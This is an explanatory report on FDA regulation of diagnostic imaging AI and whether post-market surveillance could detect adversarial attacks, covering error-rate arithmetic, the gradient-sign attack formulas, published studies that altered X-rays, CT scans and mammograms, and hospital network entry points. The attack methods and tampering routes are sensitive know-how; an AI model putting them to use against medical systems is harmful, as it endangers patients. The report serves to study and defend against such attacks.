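# Can post-market surveillance catch adversarial flaws in diagnostic imaging AI?

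## Diagnostic imaging software and the rules it is sold under

Diagnostic imaging AI is software that analyzes X-rays, CT scans, mammograms and other medical images and passes the result to a clinician. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it as a medical device, and a company needs the agency's permission to sell it. A small, deliberate change to an image, often too faint for a person to see, can reverse the software's result. An image altered for this purpose is called an adversarial image. This report examines who would find out, and how, if someone exploited this weakness in a product already on the market.

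Whether post-market surveillance can catch adversarial flaws in diagnostic imaging AI depends partly on the law. It also depends a good deal on what the software does in routine use and how often it is wrong when nobody is attacking it.

### What the software does

US regulations classify imaging AI by the job it does for the radiologist. Triage software checks images for urgent conditions such as pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall that can collapse the lung. When the software detects a possible case, it only alerts a set list of clinicians that the image needs reading soon. Under the definition in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, triage software does not mark locations in the image or remove cases from the reading queue. The usual standard of care continues alongside it. Hall (2026), in *FDA Clears Emerging AI Triage Software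 for Nine Findings on Abdominopelvic CT*, reported a new product of this type in November, with pneumothorax among its nine findings.

Detection software marks parts of an image that may be abnormal as the radiologist reads it. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) describes a recent product for chest X-rays. The product builds on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks. Diagnosis software assesses how suspicious for cancer a lesion looks once somebody has found it. Some products do both, and the regulations put them in a separate category.

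In all of these categories the clinician still makes the diagnosis. If triage software misses a pneumothorax, the image stays in the queue and a radiologist still reads it, but later than they should have. This delay can cause serious harm. But when the radiologist sees the collapsed lung, they may notice that no alert came and discover the software's error.

### Scores, thresholds and ordinary errors

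Such a product is built around a classifier, a model that assigns an image to a category, such as "suspected pneumothorax" or "not suspected." The classifier typically computes a score for each image, for example between 0 and 1, and the manufacturer sets a threshold. The software flags images that score at or above the threshold and does nothing with the rest.

Triage software gives the clinician only a flag. The FDA's *Product Classification* entry for this type of device excludes any other information from the image analysis. An image that barely reaches the threshold therefore produces the same alert as one that scores 0.99, and an image that falls just short produces no alert, just like a plainly healthy one. An attacker only needs to move the score across the threshold to change what the clinician sees.

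Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the software flags, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it leaves unflagged. A hypothetical chest X-ray triage product for pneumothorax, with round figures for easy arithmetic, has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. It processes 10,000 exams a month, and 200 of those patients have the condition. Its classifier is a locked model, which means that its parameters do not change in use and the same image always gets the same output.

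In an average month the example device would produce these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| No pneumothorax | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,160 | 8,840 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 1,160 flags are correct, fewer than one in six, even though the device is performing at its stated accuracy. Pneumothorax is rare in this group, so a 10% error rate among the 9,800 healthy patients produces 980 false alarms, far more than the number of true ones. Unflagged results are much more reliable, with one missed case in every 442 images.

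Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. If the manufacturer lowered it until sensitivity reached 95%, specificity might drop to 80% (again, invented figures). Misses would halve to 10 a month and false flags would double to 1,960. The manufacturer would need a better classifier to reduce both at once.

The example device gives 1,000 wrong answers a month without any attack, including about 20 misses. An attacker who uses an adversarial image to hide one pneumothorax raises the misses to about 21. The radiologist who comes across the extra miss sees a sick patient the device didn't flag, which already happens about 20 times a month. How well ordinary errors hide an attack depends on the device's accuracy. At 99% sensitivity and specificity, there would be 2 misses and 98 false flags a month, and a cluster of three or four extra misses might well make someone look more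 closely.

### How a product reaches the market

Federal law sorts medical devices into three classes by how much control they need, as FDA (2025) explained in a Federal Register notice. Class I devices need only the "general controls" that apply to every device, which include reporting adverse events, registering with the agency and running a quality management system. Class II devices must also meet special controls, which the FDA writes for each type of device. A device belongs in class III if it supports life, matters greatly to health or could pose an unreasonable risk, and the FDA lacks the information to show that the other controls would suffice. Manufacturers of class III devices need premarket approval, the most demanding route, which requires clinical evidence.

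Most imaging AI is in class II and reaches the market through 510(k) clearance. The manufacturer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the comparison covers intended use, technological characteristics and performance testing.

A novel device of low or moderate risk that has no predicate can take the De Novo route. A successful De Novo request creates a new device type, and later products of that type can then use 510(k). Triage software began with a De Novo request, which the FDA granted in February 2018. The agency later added the new category and its special controls to the regulations (FDA, 2020). The example device would be in class II, and its 510(k) submission would cite an earlier triage product.

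The special controls for triage software mostly cover testing and labeling. The manufacturer must describe its algorithms and their limitations, show that the software triages effectively, for example by shortening the time until a clinician reads an urgent image, and report how the software performs on its own. The test images must include enough cases to estimate performance for each important patient subgroup and type of scanner. The label must warn of situations in which the device may fail, and the regulation gives poor image quality as an example.

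The eCFR lists cybersecurity among the software documents for detection and diagnosis products but omits it from the otherwise very similar list for triage products. The omission probably matters less than it seems, because the triage list and most of the others are only examples, and a separate 2022 law, section 524B, sets security requirements for any device that can connect to the internet.

Quality management rules apply alongside the special controls. Since February 2, 2026, the quality rules have incorporated ISO 13485, the international standard for quality management at device manufacturers. According to the FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026), the new version "now specifically requires risk management." A manufacturer could include adversarial images among the risks it manages, but whether it does depends largely on its own analysis of what might go wrong.

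### How many products there are

The FDA keeps a public list of the AI devices it has authorized. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 entries on it in September. Radiology accounts for 1,230 of them (76%), followed by cardiovascular devices with 154. About 96% of the devices (1,553) reached the market through 510(k), which relies on comparison with a device already on the market. Another 40 came through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval.

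These figures are best read as a minimum. The FDA compiles the list from product codes and device summaries and does not present it as exhaustive, as MedTech Dive noted in its analysis. The list records permission to sell and does not show how many hospitals use a product or how many patients' images it processes.

Clinical trials might catch errors that daily practice misses, because they follow patients and can compare the software's answers with what those patients turned out to have. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched trial registries and the medical literature for every AI device authorized up to December 2025, and linked only 34 of the 1,357 to a registered prospective trial. Only three had studies of outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as deaths or hospital readmissions. For nearly all of these products, therefore,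 the people best placed to notice a strange pattern of errors are those who use the software at work.

### How far the FDA trusts users to notice

In October 2025 the Australian company Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to exempt certain radiology AI for triage, detection and diagnosis from 510(k) review if the manufacturer already held a clearance for a related product. The manufacturer would also have had to follow a "robust post-market plan" and take measures on transparency and training. The proposal would have relied less on review before sale and more on surveillance afterwards.

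When the FDA considers an exemption of this kind, it asks whether users would readily detect a change that affects the device's safety before that change causes harm. The petitioner argued that they would, since radiologists look at the same images as the software. The FDA disagreed and refused the petition on April 1, 2026. Carey reported in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that, according to the agency, nobody may know a patient's true disease state until after the software has contributed to a misdiagnosis. The agency gave the example of screening mammograms, where a physician often cannot tell whether the software's flag is right without a biopsy.

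According to the letter, the FDA looked at every 510(k) it had cleared under one product code over several years and found that it had put each one on hold during review, partly because of deficiencies in the performance testing. Many of the manufacturers had previously won clearance for similar software. A final order in September 2026 kept the 510(k) requirement in place. *美FDA最終令生效 放射科AI軟體上市前仍須嚴格審批* (康, 2026), a news report from Taiwan, described post-market surveillance as a second line of defense that does not replace premarket review.

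The FDA was writing about changes to the device, whereas an adversarial image changes the input and leaves the device as it was, so only part of the argument applies. The central point still holds that a user cannot tell an answer is wrong without some independent knowledge of the right one. Errors are easier to notice with the example device than with mammography software, because a pneumothorax is often visible on the X-ray and a radiologist will look at every image. The radiologist can discover that the software missed a case, but finding out why is much harder, and nothing on the worklist would prompt the radiologist to ask.

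### What the law requires after sale

Once a product is on the market, five kinds of duty bear on a flaw like this one, roughly in the order in which they would come into play:

- Manufacturers must send the FDA an adverse-event report when they learn of a death, a serious injury or certain malfunctions that may be linked to their device.
- The FDA can make surveillance after sale a special control for a class II device, but it has not done so for triage software, so manufacturers and hospitals largely decide for themselves how closely to monitor its accuracy.
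- Under section 524B, the manufacturer of an internet-capable device must have a plan to monitor, identify and address security vulnerabilities that come to light after sale.
- If a device on the market breaks the law or endangers patients, the manufacturer is expected to recall it, which can mean correcting it where it stands, and the FDA can order a recall when the danger is serious.
- A manufacturer that wants to change a cleared classifier in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness needs a new 510(k), unless the change falls within a predetermined change control plan that the FDA has already authorized.

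## How an altered image makes a classifier give the wrong answer

Each of these duties begins when somebody learns that something has gone wrong, and what they can learn depends on how the flaw works.

### What counts as an adversarial image

A classifier receives an image as a long list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. In an 8-bit image each number is one of 256 grey levels, and medical images often use more. Call the list x, and call the category that the classifier assigns to it f(x). A perturbation δ is another list of the same length, which an attacker adds to the first, pixel by pixel. The altered image x + δ is adversarial if

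f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), where |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

The cap ε limits how much any one pixel can change but not how many pixels change, and usually nearly all of them do. The definition assumes that the classifier was right about x and that the disease is as visible in x + δ as in x. Some attacks break the second assumption, which greatly affects who might notice them.

The cap on pixel changes is a rough substitute for "too faint to see." Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) justified it in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* by pointing out that an 8-bit image already discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range. Changes of that size should not affect a classifier's answer, but they did affect the answers of the classifiers they tested.

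### How an attacker finds the perturbation

The method uses the loss function and gradient calculation that developers use to train the classifier. The loss function is written J(θ, x, y), where θ stands for the model's parameters, x is an image and y is the correct answer. Its value grows as the model's answer for x moves away from y. A training program computes the gradient of the loss, which shows how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, and then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it.

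An attacker leaves the parameters alone and computes the gradient with respect to the pixels. It shows, for each pixel, whether making it brighter would raise or lower the loss. The attacker then moves every pixel by the full allowance in whichever direction raises it:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

The sign function keeps only whether each gradient value is positive or negative. Because the cap applies to each pixel separately, the attacker gains nothing by changing a pixel by less than the cap allows. Goodfellow and colleagues called this single-step attack the fast gradient sign method.

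One step can miss, because the gradient describes the loss accurately only close to the original image. The iterated form, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps of size α and computes a fresh gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xₜ, y)))

The clip operation keeps each pixel within ε of its original value. Most of the experiments on medical images use this version or a close variant.

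### Why tiny changes add up

Suppose a linear classifier multiplies each pixel's grey level by a weight and adds up the results to get the log-odds of pneumothorax. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 0.5, +1 to about 0.73, and −1 to about 0.27. The X-ray has one million pixels, and each weight is either +0.000001 or −0.000001 per grey level, with some of each.

Moving one pixel by 2 grey levels changes the log-odds by 0.000002, which is nothing. But an attacker who wants to hide the disease can darken every pixel with a positive weight and brighten every pixel with a negative one, so that all the changes push the same way:

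1,000,000 × 2 × 0.000001 = 2

An X-ray's score falls from +1 to −1, and the probability drops from 0.73 to 0.27. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier no longer flags the image.

If every pixel instead shifts by the same 2 levels but up or down at random, most of the changes cancel. What remains typically grows with the square root of the number of pixels, so the log-odds move by about 1,000 × 2 × 0.000001 = 0.002 and the probability by about 0.0004. To remove the flag, random noise would have to move the log-odds 500 times as far as it typically does, which in practice never happens. A classifier can therefore be steady under scanner noise and still fail under an attack of the same strength. Goodfellow and colleagues saw something similar when they trained networks on randomly noised images. These networks still got 86% to 90% of adversarial images wrong, compared with 89% for a network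 without the extra training.

Whether the attack works also depends on how confident the classifier was. An X-ray at +5 (a probability of 0.993) would only fall to +3 (0.95) under the 2-level attack, and the attacker would need to change each pixel by more than 5 levels to cause a miss. Borderline images need the smallest changes, and a miss on one of them would not seem unusual.

In general, the shift equals ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixels. An attacker can therefore cause a larger shift in a larger image under the same cap. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a real linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%, although the change was visible, at a quarter of the brightness range.

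Modern imaging classifiers are deep networks, which are not linear. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption and contradicted it, finding that a network's response bends more often on the way to an adversarial image than in a random direction. The linear example therefore shows how many small changes can add up to a large one, but it doesn't fully explain why the attacks also work on deep networks.

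Medical images seem to be easier targets than everyday photographs. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025) summarizes a comparison by Ma and colleagues, who suggested that the fine detail in medical images may make a model sensitive to small changes. They also suggested that the networks, which come from work on photographs, may be larger than the medical task needs. A 2026 review, *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, reports that accuracy fell to 25.6% on CT, 23.9% on mammography and 6.4% on MRI at an attack strength of ε = 0.004. This is a change of about one grey level in 256 if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

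### Attacks with and without access to the model

Computing the gradient requires the model's parameters, and an attack that uses them is called a "white-box" attack. Someone outside the company usually won't have the parameters and would need a "black-box" attack, which works without them. One option is to train a stand-in model, compute the perturbation on that, and use it against the real model. This often works, because different models trained for the same task tend to make the same mistakes on adversarial images.

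Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) tested both situations in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*. They took ResNet-50, an image network already trained on everyday photographs, and retrained it on public medical images to make three classifiers. One detected diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, another detected melanoma in photographs of skin, and the third detected pneumothorax on chest X-rays, as the example device does. The iterated attack took 20 steps, with a cap of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about five of 256 grey levels. For the black-box tests, the researchers independently trained a second model of the same design and attacked that one.

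Their results for pneumothorax include AUROC, the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. A perfect classifier has an AUROC of 1, random guessing has 0.5, and a classifier that scores the healthy image higher in every pair has 0.

| Chest X-rays | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 94.9% | 0.937 |
| Faint perturbation, white-box | 0% | 0.000 |
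| Faint perturbation, black-box | 15.1% | 0.014 |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0% | 0.000 |
| Adversarial patch, black-box | 9.7% | 0.004 |
| Ordinary patch | 92.1% | 0.539 |

When the attacker had access to the model, the faint perturbation made the classifier wrong on every X-ray, at an average confidence of 100%. When the perturbation was made on a substitute model instead, the classifier was still wrong on about 85% of X-rays. Under this black-box attack, accuracy was 37.9% on skin images and 0.01% on retinal images. The substitute had the same design as the target, which a real attacker would have to guess. Finlayson and colleagues thought this would not be hard, since most successful medical classifiers of the time started from one of a few public networks.

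The patches in the table are visible, like stickers. The researchers optimized each one over the whole training set so that it would work on any image and in many positions. For comparison, they pasted in pieces of ordinary medical images. These ordinary patches also did damage, lowering the AUROC almost to 0.5, the level of random guessing, though accuracy barely changed. Accuracy probably stayed high because a large share of the patients in the test set were healthy.

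A faint perturbation can also be universal. *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* describes patterns that fool a network when added to any input. An attacker could compute such a pattern once and use it on every later scan. In 2026, *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* extended the idea to foundation models for microscope slides. If many products share one such model, a single pattern might work against several of them.

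### Adding and removing disease

Some attackers might prefer to change what the image shows. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) altered a small part of a chest CT scan to add a lung tumor or remove an existing one. They used a generative adversarial network, a pair of models in which one produces fake images and the other is trained to distinguish them from real ones.

Three radiologists with two to seven years of experience read 80 scans without knowing that some had been altered. Researchers had added cancer to 30 scans, removed it from 30 and left 20 unchanged. According to the paper's summary, the radiologists diagnosed cancer in 99% of the scans with added tumors and called 94% of the scans with removed tumors healthy, though the detailed counts put the second figure at 90% (81 of 90 readings). A lung cancer model that had won a million-dollar competition in 2017 detected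 cancer in all 30 scans with added tumors. The paper's text says the attack fooled the model completely, but by the detailed counts the model missed the cancer in only 26 of the 30 scans with removed tumors.

The researchers then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans. The radiologists still misdiagnosed 60% of the scans with added cancer and 87% of those with cancer removed, although each figure comes from only 15 readings. Cruder fakes, made by pasting in pictures of real tumors, were much less convincing. One of the radiologists identified all ten, but also called three genuine scans fake.

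Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, did something similar with mammograms from 1,284 women. Their classifier read 363 of the original test images correctly but gave the opposite answer on the altered versions of 251 of them (69.1%). Removing signs of cancer reversed its answer on 42 of 44 images, and adding them reversed it on 209 of 319.

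Five breast imaging specialists then looked at 436 images, half of them fake, and judged only whether each was genuine. Individually, they identified between 29% and 71% of the fakes. They then studied 100 pairs of real and altered images side by side and repeated the test with a new set. Two improved clearly, but one of them also became worse at recognizing real images. The least experienced reader went from identifying 44% of the fakes to 27%.

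Even the best score looks less useful at the scale of a hospital. The radiologist who caught 71% of the fakes in the first round also rejected 6% of the genuine images. At that rate, the example device's 10,000 exams a month would produce about 600 false alarms, perhaps to catch a single fake.

If someone has painted over a tumor and the software reports no cancer, the software has classified the picture correctly, so it is a stretch to call this a flaw in the classifier. Zhou and colleagues' figures support this view. The AUROC was 0.82 on the real images and 0.94 on the fakes, when they scored the fakes by what they appeared to show. A more accurate classifier would probably give the wrong diagnosis on the fakes just as often.

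The two kinds of attack also leave different evidence. With a faint perturbation, the radiologist can still see the collapsed lung that the software missed, which is why Zhou and colleagues thought experts might catch such attacks easily. When the attacker has removed the disease from the image, the software and the radiologist agree and both are wrong. Nobody has a discrepancy to report until another scan, a biopsy or the patient's condition contradicts them.

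### A newer attack on chest X-rays

Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, tried an approach between the two. They used a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, guided by a text prompt. They had the model rebuild an existing X-ray and adjusted one artificial word in the prompt until the classifier's answer changed. The changes to the image can follow the texture of a real X-ray, and there is no fixed limit on how much each pixel can change.

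The attacks lowered AUROC for three network designs on two tasks. On the first task, detecting atelectasis (a partial collapse of the lung), AUROC fell from 0.68–0.79 on clean images to 0.39–0.56. On the second, which covered 15 categories of chest disease, it fell from around 0.8 to 0.44–0.49.

A clinician compared the images before and after the attack. Their reading stayed the same for 95.9% of the atelectasis images but only 73.8% of the multi-disease ones. The attack may therefore have changed the medical content of about a quarter of the multi-disease images, so a different answer from the classifier on those images would not clearly be a mistake. Pal and colleagues describe this as an initial check and want more radiologists to repeat it.

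They also tested defenses on one of the multi-disease classifiers, which had an AUROC of 0.80 on clean images. Two of the defenses process the image before analysis, by blurring it slightly or compressing it as a JPEG. The third is adversarial training, which means retraining the classifier on attacked images. These are its AUROCs under attack:

| Attack | No defense | Blurring | JPEG | Adversarial training |
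|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Iterated | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Diffusion | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.54 |

Blurring and compression barely helped. Adversarial training helped more, but against the diffusion attack it only raised the classifier's accuracy to slightly above chance.

Pal and colleagues conclude that their diffusion attack does more damage than older ones, but the comparison is not very convincing. In their tests, an older iterated attack lowered a ResNet classifier's score for atelectasis only from 0.756 to 0.745, whereas Finlayson's team had used the same type of attack to lower a ResNet's score for pneumothorax to zero. Pal's team probably ran the older methods well below full strength. The diffusion attack also needs the classifier's gradients, and the researchers left transfer to other models for later work, so its strength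 against a commercial product with secret parameters is unknown.

The problem extends beyond classifiers. *No Evidence of Disease*, also from 2026, studies attacks on models that write whole reports on chest CT scans.

### Where someone could alter an image

A scanner sends an X-ray over the hospital network in DICOM, the standard format for medical images, to a PACS, which stores images and distributes them to radiologists' screens and to the analysis software. That software may run in the hospital or in the cloud. Someone could in principle alter the image at any of these stages, or interfere before it exists, as in Finlayson and colleagues' hypothetical case of an ophthalmologist who puts an adversarial patch on a camera lens.

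In a covert security test at a working hospital, Mirsky and colleagues intercepted CT scans as they travelled over the network from the scanner and changed them. The hospital did not encrypt this traffic. Its PACS supplier, which had more than 2,000 installations, told the researchers that encryption was "not common practice" among its customers. That was in 2019, and hospitals may have improved since.

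In *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*, Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2025) examined 15 AI devices from various branches of medicine and judged 11 of them susceptible to false input data. They listed the PACS server as a possible entry point for one of the 11, a mammography product. They based these judgments on the devices' designs and the known weaknesses of connected equipment, so the count is weak evidence of how often an attack would succeed. It does show that a device can receive altered images through another company's software even if the manufacturer has secured its own.

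### Who would want to

Many possible attackers would not have to break into a system, because they submit the images themselves. *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019) describes the case of an insurer that pays for the removal of a mole only if a classifier confirms that it looks malignant. A dishonest clinic might first send in pictures of other patients' moles. Once the insurer started checking that each picture belonged to the right patient, the natural next step would be to add a faint perturbation to the patient's own picture to change the classifier's answer. The clinic could also limit this to borderline moles, on which even experts disagree, so a reviewer would struggle to prove fraud.

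Others might have similar reasons to alter images. A company running a drug trial could make tumors seem to shrink, if the regulator accepted software measurements as proof that a drug worked. An insurer could turn mildly positive images into negative ones and pay for fewer operations. Mirsky and colleagues also considered outsiders, and they list motives including ransom, sabotaging research, murder, and trying to push a politician out of a race with a false cancer diagnosis.

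Few of these motives fit the example device. A triage flag doesn't authorize a payment or decide a drug trial, so a fraudster has little use for it. A more likely attacker wants to make a particular patient wait longer, or to damage confidence in the hospital or the manufacturer.

### Has it happened?

In 2019, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues wrote that cutting-edge adversarial attacks had "yet to be found in the health care context." They did find plenty of similar but cruder behavior, such as doctors choosing billing codes to get past an insurer's automated checks.

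A limited search of the web and of PubMed, the main index of medical research, found no verified attack on diagnostic AI in clinical use. AI Security Wire's *Incident Report* describes a six-week manipulation of chest X-rays at an NHS trust in the East of England, supposedly confirmed in May 2026. That account is unverified, so relying on it would be unwise.

The lack of verified cases is decent evidence against large, careless attacks, which would probably have drawn attention. It is much weaker evidence against small attacks, because the misses they cause can look like the software's ordinary misses, and investigators would have little reason to compare the image with the scanner's original.

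### Would an intruder bother?

Anyone who gets into a hospital network arguably has easier ways to do harm than altering an image. They could lock the records and demand a ransom, delete scans, or change a drug dose. *Poisoned pixels, phishing, prompt injection*, Behrends's report from a 2026 radiology congress, describes a single phishing email that required no knowledge of neural networks and put a whole county's health service back on pen and paper for months.

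Some of the skepticism about adversarial attacks comes from Finlayson, who led both of the papers that raised the alarm. In his *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019), he wrote that they were "nowhere close" to the biggest concern about machine learning in medicine. He worried more about models being used on new patient populations or learning the wrong signals from their data. He did not think people were particularly likely to use such attacks to hurt patients, and noted that pacemaker hacks had been possible for over a decade but few people had felt moved to try one. He also thought attacks on imaging systems were not very realistic at the time, because he could find no insurer or regulator that used image classifiers to approve anything.

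Ransomware only works if the victim knows about it, so it is no use for fraud, which has to go unnoticed. A clinic that wants to be paid every month needs images that pass inspection every month. Someone who wants to harm one patient may also prefer an error that looks like ordinary bad luck to an outage that brings in the police. Finlayson's answer to the skeptics was mostly about such incentives, and he expected them to grow as image classifiers began to influence payments and approvals.

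This reply is more convincing for fraud than for harm. An intruder who wants a patient's cancer to go untreated would do better to remove the tumor from the scan, as Mirsky and colleagues did, because that also deceives the radiologist. A perturbation that fools only the software leaves the disease visible to the next person who opens the image. Such an attack makes most sense where the software's answer takes effect before anyone looks at the image, or without anyone looking. With triage software the attacker gains only a delay, though a few hours may be enough to harm a patient with a collapsed lung.

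## What testing before clearance measures and what it leaves out

The manufacturer has the first and best chance to find this weakness. It has the classifier's parameters, which an outside attacker would have to steal or imitate, and it must test the product anyway before the FDA will clear it.

### The evidence behind one clearance

In August 2023 the FDA cleared qXR-PTX-PE, a triage product from the Indian company Qure.ai. It does the same job as the example device and also flags pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lung. According to the public summary posted by the FDA, Qure.ai tested the software's detection of pneumothorax on 613 stored chest X-rays from hospitals across the United States. Three thoracic radiologists with at least ten years' experience established that 201 showed a pneumothorax and 412 did not, and Qure.ai compared the software's output with their findings. This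 is a standalone test, because no clinician uses the software during it.

The summary also gives results for the predicate, a chest X-ray triage product from another company, Lunit. The bracketed ranges are 95% confidence intervals, which show how far the true figure could plausibly be from the measured one.

| Pneumothorax | qXR-PTX-PE | Predicate |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 94.5% (90.4–97.2) | 88.9% (85.6–92.2) |
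| Specificity | 96.4% (94.1–98.0) | 90.5% (88.2–92.8) |
| AUROC | 0.989 | 0.963 |
| Average time to notification | 10 seconds | 14.7 seconds |

Qure.ai's target was an AUROC above 0.95, and the product met it. The table also compares the product with its predicate, but the two companies almost certainly used different images. The predicate's confidence intervals are too narrow for a test with 201 diseased scans and would fit one with about 340. Some of the gap between the products could therefore come from one set of images being easier.

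About a third of Qure.ai's test scans showed a pneumothorax, compared with 2% of the example device's exams. In the test, 93% of the software's flags were correct. With the same sensitivity and specificity on the example device's 10,000 monthly exams, the software would miss about 11 cases and raise about 357 false flags. Only about a third of its flags would be correct. Even a product that tests this well would make enough ordinary errors to hide an occasional attack.

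The test was good at finding other kinds of problems. Only 4% of the training images came from the United States and 74% came from India, so testing the software on American patients from other hospitals was a useful check on whether it would work in the United States. Qure.ai also reported results by sex and age, and included X-rays with scarring, medical hardware and other features that might confuse a classifier. Regional coverage was uneven, with only 12 scans known to come from the South and 145 from an unknown region.

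Much of this follows from the special controls. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Radiological computer aided triage and notification software* requires accuracy results with their statistical uncertainty, broken down by factors such as disease stage and imaging equipment. These breakdowns can reveal software that works on one company's scanners and fails on another's. The FDA settled on the controls in February 2018, when research on attacks against medical classifiers had barely begun.

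For some products, the manufacturer also runs a reader study, in which clinicians read the same images with and without the software. The FDA's 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, describes these studies as the usual main evidence for imaging software that helps clinicians make decisions. Triage products can be cleared without one. The FDA cleared SmartChest, a similar chest X-ray product, in May 2024 on the basis of two standalone tests of 300 cases each. A reader study would show whether radiologists catch the software's ordinary mistakes, but it normally uses unaltered images too.

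### What a random sample can prove

Suppose a manufacturer tests a classifier on 1,000 randomly chosen cases and it gets every one right. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of 1,000 correct answers in a row is (1 − p)^1000. The highest failure rate that would still produce such a run 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

The manufacturer can therefore be 95% confident that the classifier fails on no more than about 0.3% of similar cases. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases tested without a failure, so it would be 3% for 100 cases and 0.03% for 10,000.

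The bound applies only to "similar" cases, meaning cases drawn in the same way as the test cases, and an attacker doesn't draw cases at random. The linear classifier described earlier, which random noise hardly affected, shows how much this difference matters.

Suppose a tester randomly raises or lowers each pixel of the flagged X-ray by 2 grey levels. The chance that this removes the flag is less than 1 in 10^54,000, by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for sums of random numbers. The tester could repeat this check a billion times without seeing a failure, even though the 2-level attack would succeed on the first try.

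A larger test set narrows the uncertainty about patients like those in the sample, but testing on even a million unaltered images doesn't directly measure what happens when somebody alters one.

### Security testing

Manufacturers also submit security documents. The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), issued on February 3, gives the current advice. It is guidance, so manufacturers may take another approach, but section 524B makes some of the underlying duties compulsory for any device that can connect to the internet. The FDA interprets this to include devices with a USB port, so the example device, which receives images over a hospital network, would qualify.

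The FDA assesses a device against five security objectives and says they apply to devices containing AI:

- authenticity, which includes integrity (information comes from a trusted source and nobody has improperly changed it)
- authorization (only permitted users and systems have access)
- availability (the device works when it is needed)
- confidentiality
- secure and timely updates

Adversarial images mainly threaten the first objective. The FDA recommends that devices check whether anyone has modified incoming data in transit or storage. A cryptographic signature added by the scanner would let the software reject an X-ray that someone had altered in transit. It would not stop a dishonest clinic that alters an image before signing it.

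Manufacturers should also prepare a threat model that describes who might attack the system, where they could do it and what would stop them. For example, the FDA says a threat model could assume that the hospital network is hostile and that an adversary on it can "alter, drop, and replay packets." Mirsky and colleagues carried out essentially this kind of attack when they altered CT scans in transit from a hospital's scanner. A manufacturer that followed the advice would have to consider altered images, but it could respond by protecting the connection without examining how the classifier handles such images.

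Unlike in ordinary safety analysis, the FDA considers it impossible to estimate the chance of a security incident from past data, so it tells manufacturers to assess how easily someone could exploit a weakness. The lack of verified attacks on diagnostic AI is therefore not a sufficient reason to leave out adversarial images.

The FDA makes a related point about software anomalies, which are behaviors that depart from what the manufacturer specified or users need. A manufacturer might reasonably accept the risk of an anomaly that clinicians would encounter only sporadically. But an attacker could look for that anomaly and find a way to trigger it continuously, which could make the risk unacceptable.

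This describes the example device well. Its users accept about 20 scattered misses a month, but an attacker who can cause a miss on demand chooses which patient the device fails and when. Because the device's specification is 90% sensitivity, a single miss is within specification, and the manufacturer could argue that it isn't an anomaly. A wrong answer from conventional software usually points to a defect that someone can list and fix, but a classifier is expected to give some wrong answers, and the ones an attacker could cause look like those.

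### Would the recommended security tests find it?

The FDA recommends several kinds of security test, including fuzz testing and penetration testing. In fuzz testing, a program feeds the device large numbers of malformed or unexpected inputs to see whether it handles them properly. It might send a DICOM file with a missing header, an impossible image size or a patient age of minus 40. Fuzz testing is good at finding crashes and memory errors, but an adversarial X-ray is a valid file with ordinary pixel values, and the software processes it normally and returns the wrong answer. A fuzzer that changed pixels at random would have the odds calculated above of producing such an image.

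In penetration testing, skilled testers try to break into the product as an attacker would. They might find that they can intercept images between the PACS and the software. Whether they then try to fool the classifier depends on their instructions and expertise. The FDA asks for a report on the testers' independence and skills, the scope and duration of the work, the methods and the findings, so a reviewer should be able to tell whether the classifier was in scope.

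The guidance does not mention adversarial testing of models, but a manufacturer could still include it, because the FDA asks for tests of abuse cases and evidence that each protection in the threat model works, and presents its list of tests as incomplete. The agency could also ask for adversarial testing during review. If a new device faces a threat that its predicate did not, the FDA may request more performance data and refuse clearance if the data are inadequate. The FDA's example is nursing station software that lacks the encryption needed against a recently discovered threat. It is less clear how this would work for adversarial images, since the predicate probably has the same weakness.

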